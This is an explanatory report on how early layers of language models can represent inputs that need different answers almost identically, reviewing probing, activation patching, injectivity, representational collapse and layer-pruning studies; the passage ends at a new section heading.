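# Aliasing at shallow layers of large language models: when inputs that look alike lead to different actions, and how to detect it

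## What does it mean for a shallow layer to alias two inputs?

A large language model is a neural network that uses a fixed series of steps, called layers, to compute how a text should continue. Researchers can record the numbers that each layer produces. A layer aliases two inputs when its numbers for both look the same under a stated comparison, even though the inputs call for different actions. Aliasing at shallow (early) layers matters to anyone who wants to act on these numbers before the model finishes, for example to save computation by stopping early or to block a harmful command before it is sent.

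Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, illustrate the difficulty with the prompts "Is 13 prime, and why?" and "Is 14 prime, and why?". The prompts differ in one token near the beginning and are identical after it, but the right answer is yes for 13 and no for 14. The same problem can have higher stakes. Suppose an agent's instructions start by naming either a test database or a production database, then continue identically for several pages. If they end with a request to delete a table, whether the agent should comply depends on that one early word.

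### Layers and readouts

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, then keeps one vector (a list of typically several thousand numbers) for each token position and updates it at every layer. This running vector is the residual stream. The update is an addition. If $h_{\ell,i}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

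$$h_{\ell+1,i} = h_{\ell,i} + f_{\ell+1}(h_{\ell,1}, \dots, h_{\ell,i}).$$

The function $f$ has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier positions but not later ones, and a part that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The final action is the discrete output that matters for the task, such as an answer option, a call to a software tool or a refusal, and it consists of one or more such tokens.

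A ten-token prompt in a model with 4,096 numbers per vector yields about 41,000 numbers at each layer, so researchers usually compare something smaller. A readout is whatever they compute from a layer to compare inputs or predict the action. It can be the vector at one position, a projection of that vector onto a few directions, a cluster label or a single score. Researchers often use a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained to predict some property from a layer's activations. For example, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) fed open models sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes whose inner state can't be observed directly. When the models predicted the sequences nearly as well as possible, a linear map from the residual stream could recover the belief state, meaning the probabilities that an ideal observer would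 assign to the hidden states.

A layer is shallow if it comes before the one at which the model's final action can be reliably read off, so which layers count as shallow depends on the model and the task. *Claim Laundering* (2026) examines models that make decisions for software agents. In models with 32 layers, linear probes began at around layer 16 to detect whether a phone agent's last step had taken effect, and they worked best at roughly 55 to 75 per cent of the depth. The probes read the outcome of an earlier step rather than the model's own next action, but the result shows that about half of a network's layers can come before the point where a decisive fact becomes readable.

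### The definition

Take a readout $r_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, a distance $d$ with a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and a rule $A$ that assigns each input its final action. Two inputs $x$ and $y$ form an aliased pair when

$$d\big(r_\ell(x), r_\ell(y)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad A(x) \ne A(y).$$

The definition needs a tolerance because a transformer almost never gives two different prompts exactly the same vectors throughout.

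Close readouts are harmless when the two inputs lead to the same action, because the inputs did not need to be told apart. Seddik and Fard reword the question about 13 and, in another variant, put an irrelevant sentence about *Hamlet* before it. The answer stays the same, so a good representation can leave out both changes. Their requirement is stricter than the absence of aliasing. Under a fixed decoding rule, two inputs should share a representation if and only if the model's outputs for them mean the same. An aliased pair violates the half of this condition that forbids inputs with different outputs from sharing a representation. Seddik and Fard apply the condition to "thought representations", vectors meant to replace written reasoning. A shallow layer can fail it without harming the answer, because the rest of the network comes after that layer.

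Whether a layer aliases two prompts also depends on the readout, the similarity rule and the action, so "layer 3 aliases these prompts" is at best shorthand. The prime questions show this. Before the first attention step, the vector at the last position depends only on the closing question mark and its place in the text. If that vector is the readout, the distance between the two prompts is exactly zero, and the pair is aliased because the answers differ. If the readout is instead the vector at the position of the number, the prompts differ from the start. If the readout stays at the closing position but the action is only whether the model answers or refuses, the pair is not aliased, because the model answers both prompts. The similarity rule matters too, since a large enough $\varepsilon$ makes any two prompts count as alike.

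*Claim Laundering* compares two readouts of one model, the decision model's own score and a linear probe on its internal state, in situations where successful and failed steps carried the same written claim of success. The intermediate layers held usable evidence about the real outcome, but the model's output probability did not reliably reflect it. Someone who compared situations by that score could therefore mistake a failure for a success where the probe would have told them apart. Seddik and Fard's notion of separability requires only that *some* projection hold two representations apart by more than a margin $\delta$, so a pair can be separable even if one readout aliases it.

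The tolerance must also suit the layer, because residual-stream vectors tend to grow longer with depth, so the same distance can be large at layer 2 and trivial at layer 30. Closeness within a tolerance is not transitive, since $x$ may be close to $y$, and $y$ to $z$, while $x$ and $z$ are too far apart to count as alike. Sorting many inputs into groups therefore requires another rule.

### Chosen actions and best actions

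The symbol $A(x)$ can mean the action the model takes, which we find by running the model to the end. It can also mean the best action, which we can only determine with an outside standard such as arithmetic, an answer key or a measured reward. If the model answers both prime questions correctly, these two actions are the same.

The best action and the chosen action can differ when the model errs. A model that answers yes for both 13 and 14 takes the same action where the best actions differ. If a shallow readout finds the two prompts alike, they are aliased with respect to the best action but not the chosen one, and the distinction between them may never have become effective at any layer. The model may also answer yes to the question about 13 and no to a rewording of it. The chosen actions then differ although nothing in the task calls for a difference, and a readout that treats the prompts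 as the same is arguably doing better than the model.

The definition of aliasing should use the action the model chooses if the goal is to predict from an early layer what the model will do, and the best action if the goal is to decide from that layer what ought to happen. If a study doesn't specify which action it means, its count of aliased pairs will mix gaps in the representation with the model's ordinary mistakes.

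The best-action reading has the advantage that it comes with a measure of how much is at stake. For two actions $a$ and $b$ with values $Q(x,a)$ and $Q(x,b)$, the action gap is

$$g(x) = Q(x,a) - Q(x,b).$$

The sign of the gap $g$ indicates which action is better for the input $x$, and its size indicates by how much. A difference between two inputs is decision-relevant if it changes which action is chosen or which is best. With only two actions, it changes the best action when it flips the sign of $g$. Two inputs whose gaps are near zero but opposite in sign can meet this definition even though the difference hardly matters.

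### Sampling noise and ambiguous prompts

Language models usually pick their tokens at random according to the computed probabilities, so the same prompt can yield "yes" on one run and "no" on another. Every such prompt would then be aliased with itself. Defining $A(x)$ by a fixed decoding rule avoids this. The simplest such rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a theory of models that send inputs through specialised modules. Its deterministic statements assume either greedy execution or one fixed set of random draws.

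Greedy decoding can also exaggerate the difference between two prompts. A model that gives yes a 51 per cent probability on one prompt and no a 51 per cent probability on another has nearly the same disposition both times, but the greedy actions are opposite. For inputs that the model has not yet answered, Seddik and Fard avoid this problem by comparing the whole distribution of possible outputs. Researchers who need a discrete action can at least sample each prompt repeatedly and check that the actions differ more between the two prompts than within either.

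Aliasing differs from ambiguity in the input. In an aliased pair, each input must contain enough information to determine its action. The prompts about 13 and 14 do, so whatever makes them look alike happens inside the model or in the readout. "Is it prime?" is ambiguous when the conversation contains no number, and no layer of any model could supply the missing number.

### From perceptual aliasing to state aliasing

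The idea of aliasing is older than language models. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards what to do in each state. Their agent manipulated coloured blocks and perceived them through two movable markers, which gave it 20 bits of information at a time. Blocks that no marker pointed at were almost invisible to it, so one internal state could stand for several states of the world, and one state of the world could produce several internal states, depending on where the markers were. Whitehead and Ballard called this overlap perceptual aliasing, a term they had used a year earlier in *Active Perception and Reinforcement Learning*.

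*The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well* (2013) describes a typical case from a blocks world. The agent must pick up a green block and is looking at a red one. It cannot tell whether the green block is underneath, so it doesn't know whether to lift the red block or keep searching. If it remembers that it has just looked up from a green block, it knows to lift the red one.

Whitehead and Ballard's definition covers any overlap, harmful or not. Chrisman's *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (1992) narrowed it to situations that look identical to immediate perception but require different responses. Its example is a robot that can see only forward and needs to know whether a battery charger is behind it. This definition is very close to the one above. The important difference is that the robot receives the same image in both situations, so its input is itself ambiguous.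 When two prompts differ in a token, the model's input contains the difference, but a shallow readout still merges them.

An action-based definition of aliasing ignores differences in value between states that share a best action, as one of Whitehead and Ballard's examples shows. Eight states stand in a row, with a reward of 5,000 for reaching the last, and each further step of delay multiplies the reward's value by 0.8. The agent perceives a state five steps from the goal and a state two steps from it as the same. Moving right is best in both, so they are not aliased in the sense used here. If a step left leads one state back, the action gap is about 737 in the distant state and 1,440 in the near one. Whitehead and Ballard still class the merged state as inconsistent, because moving right is worth 2,048 in the distant state and 4,000 in the near one. Their agent learned from averaged returns,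 and an average that was wrong for both states was enough to pull it away from the best policy. The action-based definition is adequate for a model running with fixed weights, which doesn't learn from such averages, but not once someone trains or plans on top of the merged representation.

Whitehead and Ballard write that aliasing can be "a blessing or a curse". It can help because an agent that ignores irrelevant detail has a far smaller problem to solve. Research on state abstraction asks which states one may merge on purpose. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, grouped earlier proposals under five criteria, which they restate in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice, made up of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.)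 The strictest criterion requires merged states to have the same immediate rewards and transitions. A much looser one preserves only the best action and its value, which is essentially what Whitehead and Ballard required of a consistent state. The loosest preserves only the best action. In this report's terms, it permits any merger that creates no aliased pair with respect to the best action. Jong and Stone had earlier proposed a criterion of this loosest type in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, where they asked whether a feature of the state matters to optimal behaviour.

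Walsh and colleagues describe a small grid world with four variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. The criteria differ in how many of these variables they let one discard. Preserving the values of all actions under optimal play requires both coordinates and the colour. Preserving only the best action and its value requires the two coordinates, and preserving only the best action requires a single coordinate. However, planning on the states merged under this last criterion can produce a policy that is not optimal in the original world. The other four criteria rule this out.

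Later papers have extended the term in several ways. In robotics, *Robust Active Perception via Data-association aware Belief Space planning* (2016) calls two scenes exactly aliased if they can produce the same noise-free observation. It also gives a probabilistic version, in which two observation probabilities differ by less than a small $\varepsilon$. This definition includes a tolerance but doesn't refer to actions. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) defines task aliasing as two different tasks producing exactly the same internal state, and proves that this is unavoidable when the internal state can carry too little information for the variety of tasks. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) defines adequacy relative to a particular task loss, so a representation can pass a general statistical test and still lack what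 the task requires.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the current usage closest to the one in this report. It surveys world models, which are learned models that predict what an agent's actions would lead to, and defines state aliasing as the failure of an internal state to distinguish physical situations that produce the same available input. It lists three possible causes: the observation lacks necessary information, the model has compressed away a critical feature, or the model has not integrated the history correctly. The survey also notes that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe, so a state may be adequate for one question and aliased for another. The first cause is what this report earlier set aside as ambiguity in the input. A shallow layer of a language model is closest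 to the third, because the deciding token is in the prompt but attention may not yet have carried it to the position that the readout uses.

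## How can two inputs that look alike at a shallow layer lead to different actions?

In a single pass over a prompt, everything that a transformer computes after layer $\ell$ depends on the residual stream at that layer. Let $H_\ell(x)$ be the whole of it for input $x$, a table with one vector for each token position. The remaining layers have fixed weights, so together they form one fixed function $G_\ell$, and

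$$p(\text{next token} \mid x) = G_\ell\big(H_\ell(x)\big).$$

If $H_\ell(x) = H_\ell(y)$, the model must give both inputs the same probabilities for the next token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) rely on the same fact in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* when they treat a model's last vector as a deterministic function of the full table at any earlier layer. So if a model answers the questions about 13 and 14 differently, then at every layer, including the shallowest, at least one position must hold different vectors for the two prompts.

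Equal vectors at layer $\ell$ guarantee the same prediction only for the first token of an action, and some actions, such as tool calls, take several tokens. To produce the second token, the model runs the first one through all its layers. In the layers below $\ell$, it attends to the prompt's vectors from those layers, which may differ between the two inputs even when the vectors at layer $\ell$ are equal.

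Two inputs that look alike at a shallow layer but lead to different actions must therefore differ somewhere in that layer. A comparison can miss or discount the difference in three ways. It may cover one position while the deciding information is still at another, waiting for attention to move it in a later layer. The difference may be small at that layer and grow later. Or the readout may discard the direction in which the inputs differ. More than one of these can apply to the same pair.

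### The deciding information is at another position

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, and early in the network the vector at a position still mostly reflects the token there. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) translated the vectors of Gemma-2-2B back into words. The early layers mostly gave the current input token, the middle layers often gave nothing meaningful, and the shift towards the next token came only around layer 17 of 26. A readout that takes only the last position at a shallow layer can therefore miss a decisive word further back.

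In an idealised example, a model receives a string of bits and must answer whether the number of ones is odd or even (the string's parity). Before the first layer, each position holds its own bit. Each layer then combines the parity held at a position with the parity of the equally long stretch just before it, so after layer $\ell$ the last position holds the parity of the last $2^\ell$ bits. The strings 00010110 and 00000110 differ only in their fourth bit.

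| After layer | Bits summarised at the last position | 00010110 | 00000110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | last 1 | even | even |
| 1 | last 2 | odd | odd |
| 2 | last 4 | even | even |
| 3 | all 8 | odd | even |

The strings share their last four bits, so the last position is identical for both after two layers. It differs after the third layer, and the answers are opposite. The full-state constraint holds throughout because other positions differ earlier. Position four differs from the start, positions four and five differ after one layer, and positions four to seven differ after two. Comparing the whole table at layer 2 would therefore distinguish the strings.

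Under this scheme, a difference $k$ positions before the end reaches the last position at the first layer for which $2^\ell > k$. If the word "production" appeared 3,000 tokens before the request to delete a table, the last position would match its counterpart in the "test" input until layer 12. But transformers don't have to work this way, because attention can reach any earlier position in one step. A model that only has to look up one word could fetch it much sooner. Doubling is a natural solution when every token matters and their effects have to be combined in order.

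### Which algorithm do trained models learn?

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for this kind of doubling in trained models. They generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, and trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes to give the current order after every rearrangement. Each rearrangement has a parity, which is odd or even depending on how many swaps of two objects produce it. The bit task above is a reduced version of this problem that tracks only the parity.

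The paper describes four algorithms a model could use. The model could apply the rearrangements one by one, using one layer for each. It could process them all in parallel in a fixed number of layers, which is possible in theory for three objects. It could combine neighbouring stretches of rearrangements, doubling their length at each layer (the associative algorithm). Or it could compute the parity of the result in a few early layers and work out the rest by doubling (the parity-associative algorithm).

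To tell these mechanisms apart, Li and colleagues used activation patching, which means replacing part of one run's activations with those of another to see whether the output changes. They altered the first rearrangement in a sequence, ran the model, and at one layer restored the original vectors from the first position up to some position $t$. If the output returned to the original answer, the restored stretch still contained something the model used. The stretch they had to restore grew roughly exponentially with depth, as doubling predicts. The share of sequences whose final order linear probes could recover also rose roughly exponentially from layer to layer. Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation or of a fully parallel solution.

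Every model that solved the task fell into one of the two doubling types, and which one it learned could depend only on the order of the training data. In the parity-associative models, some early attention heads focused on the odd rearrangements. With three objects, the clearest of these heads did so at about 90 per cent of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the associative models exceeded about 3 per cent. Probes could also recover the parity of the result from early layers. A parity-associative model would therefore separate the two bit strings early, while an associative model might not do so until the third layer. Two models with the same architecture and accuracy can thus alias different inputs at the same depth.

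At a single layer, a parity-associative model can also separate the inputs needed for one question while aliasing those needed for another. Three objects have six possible orders, three of each parity. At around the second layer, a probe gave the correct order a probability of about one third, as one would expect if the last position already held the parity but nothing that distinguished the three orders within it. This layer is sufficient if the action is to answer "odd or even", but it still merges three different answers if the action is to name the order.

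Li and colleagues note that the patterns they found are necessary for each algorithm but don't prove that a model uses it. They also leave open whether models track situations in ordinary language in the same way. Most prompts are less demanding than this task, where changing any single step alters the result. The experiments are good evidence that trained transformers can merge distant information in late layers, but they don't establish how many layers this takes in a typical prompt.

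### A small difference that grows

The other two explanations apply even if the comparison covers every position. Take a state with only two numbers, and let the inputs produce the vectors $(100, 1)$ and $(100, -1)$. Their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, is

$$\frac{100 \cdot 100 + 1 \cdot (-1)}{100^2 + 1^2} = \frac{9999}{10001} \approx 0.9998.$$

The two inputs are almost the same by this measure, but they lead to opposite actions if the model answers yes when the second number is positive and no when it is negative.

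Later layers can make the difference obvious. If each layer adds twice the second coordinate to itself, that coordinate triples each time while the first stays at 100. The cosine similarity is still 0.98 after two layers, then falls to 0.86 after three and 0.21 after four. After five layers, the vectors are $(100, 243)$ and $(100, -243)$, and their similarity is $-0.71$. The later layers added no information and only changed the scale of what was there at the start.

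If the rest of the network can stretch any distance by at most a factor $K$, two states at distance $\delta$ can produce outputs at most $K\delta$ apart. Small shallow differences would be harmless if $K$ were close to 1, but the factors of successive layers multiply, so twenty layers that could each stretch a difference by 1.5 would allow a factor of more than 3,000. A tolerance that looks strict at layer 4 may therefore be far too loose to guarantee the same action. Greedy decoding can also turn a slight change in the final probabilities into a different action.

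Some evidence suggests that small differences grow in real models. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) replaced single tokens in 500 film reviews with their nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. They kept the five replacements in each review that changed the input vectors least and followed the effect through a 12-layer BERT model trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. On average, the distance between the original and altered reviews increased with depth, except at the last layer. However, BERT doesn't generate text, and its attention runs in both directions. The replaced tokens were mostly punctuation marks and numbers, which rarely affect whether a review is positive. The experiment supports the claim that distances can grow but doesn't show that the growth changed any action.

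### A readout that discards the difference

The vectors $(100, 1)$ and $(100, -1)$ can also illustrate a failure of the readout alone. If a researcher keeps only the first coordinate, perhaps because it accounts for most of the vectors' length, the measured distance between the two inputs is zero. If the researcher instead subtracts the average of the two vectors, $(100, 0)$, the results are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and the cosine similarity drops from 0.9998 to $-1$, even though the model's state is the same in both cases.

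This also makes it harder to distinguish a small difference from a badly chosen readout. A gap of 2 is tiny next to a coordinate of 100, but if the second coordinate stays between $-1$ and 1 for all the prompts a model receives, 2 is the largest gap that can occur in that direction. Whether the shallow difference counts as small depends on the comparison, so the choice of distance measure matters a lot when grouping inputs.

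A readout can fail even when it has access to all the coordinates. In some of the associative models that Li and colleagues trained, linear probes could recover the final order of the objects in late layers, yet no linear probe could recover its parity at any layer. The order determines the parity, but the shape of the representation keeps a linear probe from reading it. If four answers sit at the corners of a square, for example, a straight line can separate any one corner from the rest, but no straight line can separate one diagonal pair from the other. If parity is the same within each diagonal pair and different between them, a linear probe for parity fails even though the model has already worked out the full answer.

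### Can a model give two prompts exactly the same vector?

Nikolaou and colleagues' main theorem is that, with probability one, any two different prompts produce different vectors at the last position of the final layer in a transformer that reads from left to right. They call such a model injective, meaning that it never maps two different inputs to the same output vector.

The proof uses the squared distance between the vectors of two prompts, as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, which means that it equals a power series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can choose weights that separate the prompts, for example by making one attention head focus on the first token in which they differ. A random starting point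 for training therefore has zero probability of causing a collision, where both prompts have exactly the same vector. The final step is to prove that a finite number of ordinary gradient steps can't squeeze a region with volume into a set without any, so training doesn't create collisions either.

They also searched for collisions directly. They drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, The Pile (a large mixed text collection) and computer code, and compared the last vectors of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons in all. They counted a pair as colliding if its vectors were less than $10^{-6}$ apart, and found none in any model or layer. In a second test, they took the ten prompts with the closest last vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. Again there were no collisions. The closest pairs in the first test were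 these distances apart:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |

The closest pair at one layer may not be the closest at another, so the rows don't follow a single pair of prompts. Part of the increase may come from the vectors generally growing with depth. Still, the smallest distance in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B is about a thousand times the collision threshold.

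The paper supports this with an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from the vectors at all its positions in one layer. Working from left to right, the algorithm tries tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed vector. In a test on GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long. Recovery from the last vector alone should be possible in principle, but the paper leaves an efficient method for that to future work.

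The parity example, where the last position was exactly the same for both strings after two layers, doesn't contradict this because it assumes attention that picks out one earlier position and ignores all others. Real attention gives every earlier position at least a tiny weight, so a trace of the fourth bit would normally reach the last position after the first layer, but that trace may be too small to be useful. The theorem rules out aliasing when the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero and the readout is the full vector. It sets no minimum distance between vectors, and a researcher who sorts prompts into groups will need a tolerance far above $10^{-6}$.

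### Nearly identical is sometimes enough

In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence with the same sequence with its last token repeated once more. They proved that if information about token positions fades with distance, the last vectors of the two sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer. They call this representational collapse.

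Two inputs can look alike at a shallow layer because attention computes a weighted average. The weights add up to one, so a single extra token among thousands can hardly change the result. The residual stream carries each position's own token forward, which would normally keep the inputs apart, but here both sequences end in the same token, so this contribution is identical. The vectors therefore enter the next layer almost equal, and the same argument applies there.

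When Gemma 7B was asked to count the ones in a sequence of about 50 ones, the difference between the last-layer vectors for that sequence and a slightly longer one was already close to the limit of the machine's precision. Varying the digits delayed this convergence, but the distance between the vectors still tended to shrink as the sequences grew. When the task was to copy a long string of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

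Rounding can erase a small difference between a model's internal vectors for two inputs. Many models use bf16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values near 100 are half a unit apart, so it stores both 100.1 and 100.2 as 100. Barbero and colleagues conclude that counting becomes impossible for some inputs, since two sequences with different correct counts receive the same answer. They also report that Gemini 1.5, asked for the last digit of a long run of ones followed by a zero, began to answer "one" at a length of about 300. That fits the theory, but they couldn't examine Gemini's internal vectors, and the model dates from 2024.

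Both results can be true at once, just as $1/n$ is never zero but eventually falls below any threshold as $n$ grows. Injectivity concerns whether prompts of limited length have exactly equal representations when computed with real numbers, while collapse concerns what happens to representations as prompts get longer. Collapse becomes a practical problem when rounding removes the remaining difference. The evidence also covers different inputs. Nikolaou and colleagues sampled ordinary text and code, and neither of their searches targeted long runs of a repeated token. Collapse doesn't affect all long inputs either. Barbero and colleagues show that the attention weights for the alternating patterns 1010… and 0101… can stay apart at any length.

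Collapse also affects actions differently from the earlier examples. In the parity task, later layers separate two inputs that looked alike. When the last vectors collapse in the final layer, no layer remains to separate the inputs, so the model chooses the same action for both even though the best actions differ. Such a pair is aliased with respect to the best action only.

According to the same paper, under simplifying assumptions, how much a distant token can affect the last position depends on the sum over all paths between them, each weighted by the attention along it. The number of paths increases quickly with depth. For a token 1,000 positions back, there is one path through one layer, 1,001 through two layers and more than 500,000 through three. Information from distant tokens therefore has few paths to the last position at a shallow layer. More paths don't guarantee more influence,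 though, since the weights along each may be tiny.

### How word overlap makes inputs look alike

In ordinary text, two inputs probably look alike most often because they share most of their words. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested how strongly shared wording affects representations at each layer. They compared an original sentence with a paraphrase that has the same meaning and a distractor that shares many of the original's words but means something else. For the original "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes", the paraphrase has "individuals" who are "positioned close to" the table, and the distractor changes only "open" to "closed".

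A layer passes the test on such a set if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. The paper used two readouts, the vector at the last position and the average over all positions. It applied the test to 125,000 sets from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements, and 4,752 from SugarCrepe++, a collection of image captions. The models were versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, plus two embedding models, which are trained to place texts with similar meanings close together.

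Averaging fails before the first layer because one decisive word has little weight among many shared ones. Suppose that each word is one token and that the vectors of different words are at right angles and equally long. The pizza distractor shares eight of nine words with the original, so the cosine similarity of their averages is $8/9 \approx 0.89$. The paraphrase has eleven words and shares six with the original, so their similarity is only $6/\sqrt{99} \approx 0.60$. Using the last position alone can also fail, because it mostly reflects the final word until attention has brought in information from earlier words. In one example from CounterFact, the original and the distractor concern different people but both end in "from", while the paraphrase ends in "to", so the original would look closer to the distractor than to the paraphrase.

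Rizwan and colleagues found these errors throughout the models' layers, though they were less frequent in the later ones. With averaged vectors, performance often dipped in the middle layers and then recovered. Further training to follow instructions made little difference in about the first half of the layers and helped more after that. The embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact, where the distractor usually names a different subject, but struggled with captions in which only an attribute or a relation had changed.

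The middle-layer dip complicates the idea that shallow layers represent words and deep layers represent meaning. In the same study, linear probes trained to recover the token at each position worked very well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, where word overlap caused the most errors. So a layer can group sentences by shared words even when the words are harder to read from it. The dip also means that moving from a shallow layer to a somewhat deeper one won't necessarily reduce aliasing.

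The study's test is related to aliasing but doesn't measure it directly. It checks which of two sentences is closer, without a fixed tolerance, and defines the right answer by meaning instead of by the model's final action. Two captions about open and closed boxes may call for the same action in one task and opposite actions in another. The study also presents its probing results as diagnostic, so they don't establish that the model relies on the misleading similarity when it produces an answer.

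One of their experiments measured something closer to behaviour. They edited individual facts in a model's weights and then checked prompts about unrelated facts, where the answers should have stayed the same. The most probable next token changed in 56.6 per cent of the prompts that shared wording with the edited fact and in 49.3 per cent of those that did not. Both rates are high, so the editing method clearly had wide side effects of its own. The gap between them is modest, but it suggests that shared wording affects what a model does as well as how similar its vectors look.

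## At what depth do the differences that decide the action become visible?

Differences relevant to a model's answer usually become easy to read around the middle of the network, but the exact depth depends on what researchers look for and which readout they use. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that track the answer itself from layer to layer. Other experiments track the wording of the task, the type of reasoning step or a hidden fact in a game, none of which determines the final action on its own.

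### When the correct answer takes the lead

A language model can often lose several layers with little harm, then fail abruptly when a few more are removed. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause by tracking a model's answers to multiple-choice questions from layer to layer. The models were Llama3-8B and Llama2-7B, which have 32 layers each, and Qwen3-4B, which has 36. The main tests were ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of school science questions, and HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a scene.

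Shi and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts an earlier layer's vector into scores (logits) for the next token, as if the network ended there. They first applied the model's final normalisation step so that scores from different depths were comparable.

Their first measure, Decision Margin, compares the score of the correct option with that of its strongest rival. If $z_{i,c}$ is the score of the correct option for question $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $z_{i,j}$ is the score of another option, then

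$$DM(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(z_{i,c} - \max_{j \ne c} z_{i,j}\Big).$$

The margin was negative in the early layers, then rose sharply above zero and stayed there. It crossed zero at layer 18 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 in Llama2-7B and layer 30 in Qwen3-4B. Shi and colleagues call the layers before the crossing the silent phase and those after it the decisive phase.

A layer with no information about the answer would have a negative average margin, because the correct option has to beat the best of several rivals. If the scores of four options were independent draws from one normal distribution, the margin would average about $-0.85$ standard deviations. But a layer with useful information can have a negative average margin too. If the correct option leads by 1 on 60 per cent of questions and trails by 2 on the rest, the average is $-0.2$, even though the layer favours the right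 answer on most questions. The crossing therefore marks only where the average margin becomes positive, and some answers may be settled well before that layer.

Decision Margin also concerns the best action, not the one the model chooses. On HellaSwag, Llama2-7B did so badly that its margin stayed negative through the last layer, even with the network intact. The model still chose an option every time, so its chosen action must become readable at some layer, but Decision Margin can't show which one.

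### Which option a layer prefers

The second measure, Option Frequency, is the share of questions for which an option has the highest score at a given layer. On ARC-Challenge, a single option dominated in roughly the first 13 layers of Llama3-8B, whatever the question. Between layers 13 and 18, preferences spread across the options, and then closely matched the real distribution of correct answers. The silent phase thus has two parts, and the model's preferences start to vary with the question some layers before the correct option leads on average.

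Option Frequency comes close to describing aliasing, because reading out the highest-scoring option sorts questions into groups. If option A scores highest at a layer for every question, and the correct answers are spread evenly over four options, three quarters of all pairs of questions are aliased with respect to the best action, meaning that they fall in the same group but have different correct answers.

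However, the measure can't show when this aliasing ends. If a layer's readout were random, giving each option a quarter of the time, its frequencies would be perfectly balanced. But two questions would share a readout with probability 1/4 and need different answers with probability 3/4, so about 19 per cent of pairs would still be aliased. A layer whose readout was always the correct option would have the same frequencies and no aliased pairs.

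### What happens when layers are removed

Shi and colleagues removed layers one at a time, always choosing the one that changed its input vectors least. They removed layers from the decisive phase first. Both Llama models still worked with 12.5 per cent of their layers gone, but their performance had collapsed at 37.5 per cent, when the procedure had begun to cut into the silent phase. In the collapsed models, the Decision Margin stayed negative through the last remaining layer. The answer evidently depends on computation in the silent layers, even though the logit lens can't yet recover the answer from them.

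The researchers also removed selected layers around the crossing in Llama3-8B. These are the resulting accuracies in per cent:

| Test | Without 17 | Without 19 | Without 17 and 18 | Without 18 and 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 72.3 | 82.7 | 55.0 | 65.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 84.7 | 93.1 | 68.0 | 80.4 |
| HellaSwag | 47.4 | 71.9 | 37.6 | 51.0 |
| MMLU | 57.0 | 64.7 | 41.4 | 54.5 |
| PIQA | 80.6 | 79.9 | 77.1 | 79.5 |
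| BoolQ | 81.2 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 58.1 | 57.5 | 57.2 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the layers just before the crossing are a bottleneck for the decision. The first four tests strongly support this, but the last three, which offer only two options per question, do not. In those three, removing layer 17 did no more damage than removing layer 19. Evidently, a layer that is critical for one kind of question can be dispensable for another.

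Qwen3-4B is another exception. The fourth layer that the procedure removed from it was layer 2, deep in the silent phase, and the model didn't collapse, so the claim that removing a layer from the silent phase causes immediate collapse is too strong. Across combinations of model and test, a later crossing went with an earlier collapse (a correlation of $-0.96$), but these combinations come from only three models.

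The same study shows how much the choice of position matters. The researchers removed half the layers of Llama3-8B and checked which layer of the original model the last remaining layer most resembled on ARC-Challenge. It was layer 24 when they averaged the vectors over all positions, but layer 9 when they used only the position where the model gives its answer. The pruned model performed poorly, which is more consistent with its last layer resembling a shallow layer than a deep one.

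### Two ways of asking the same question

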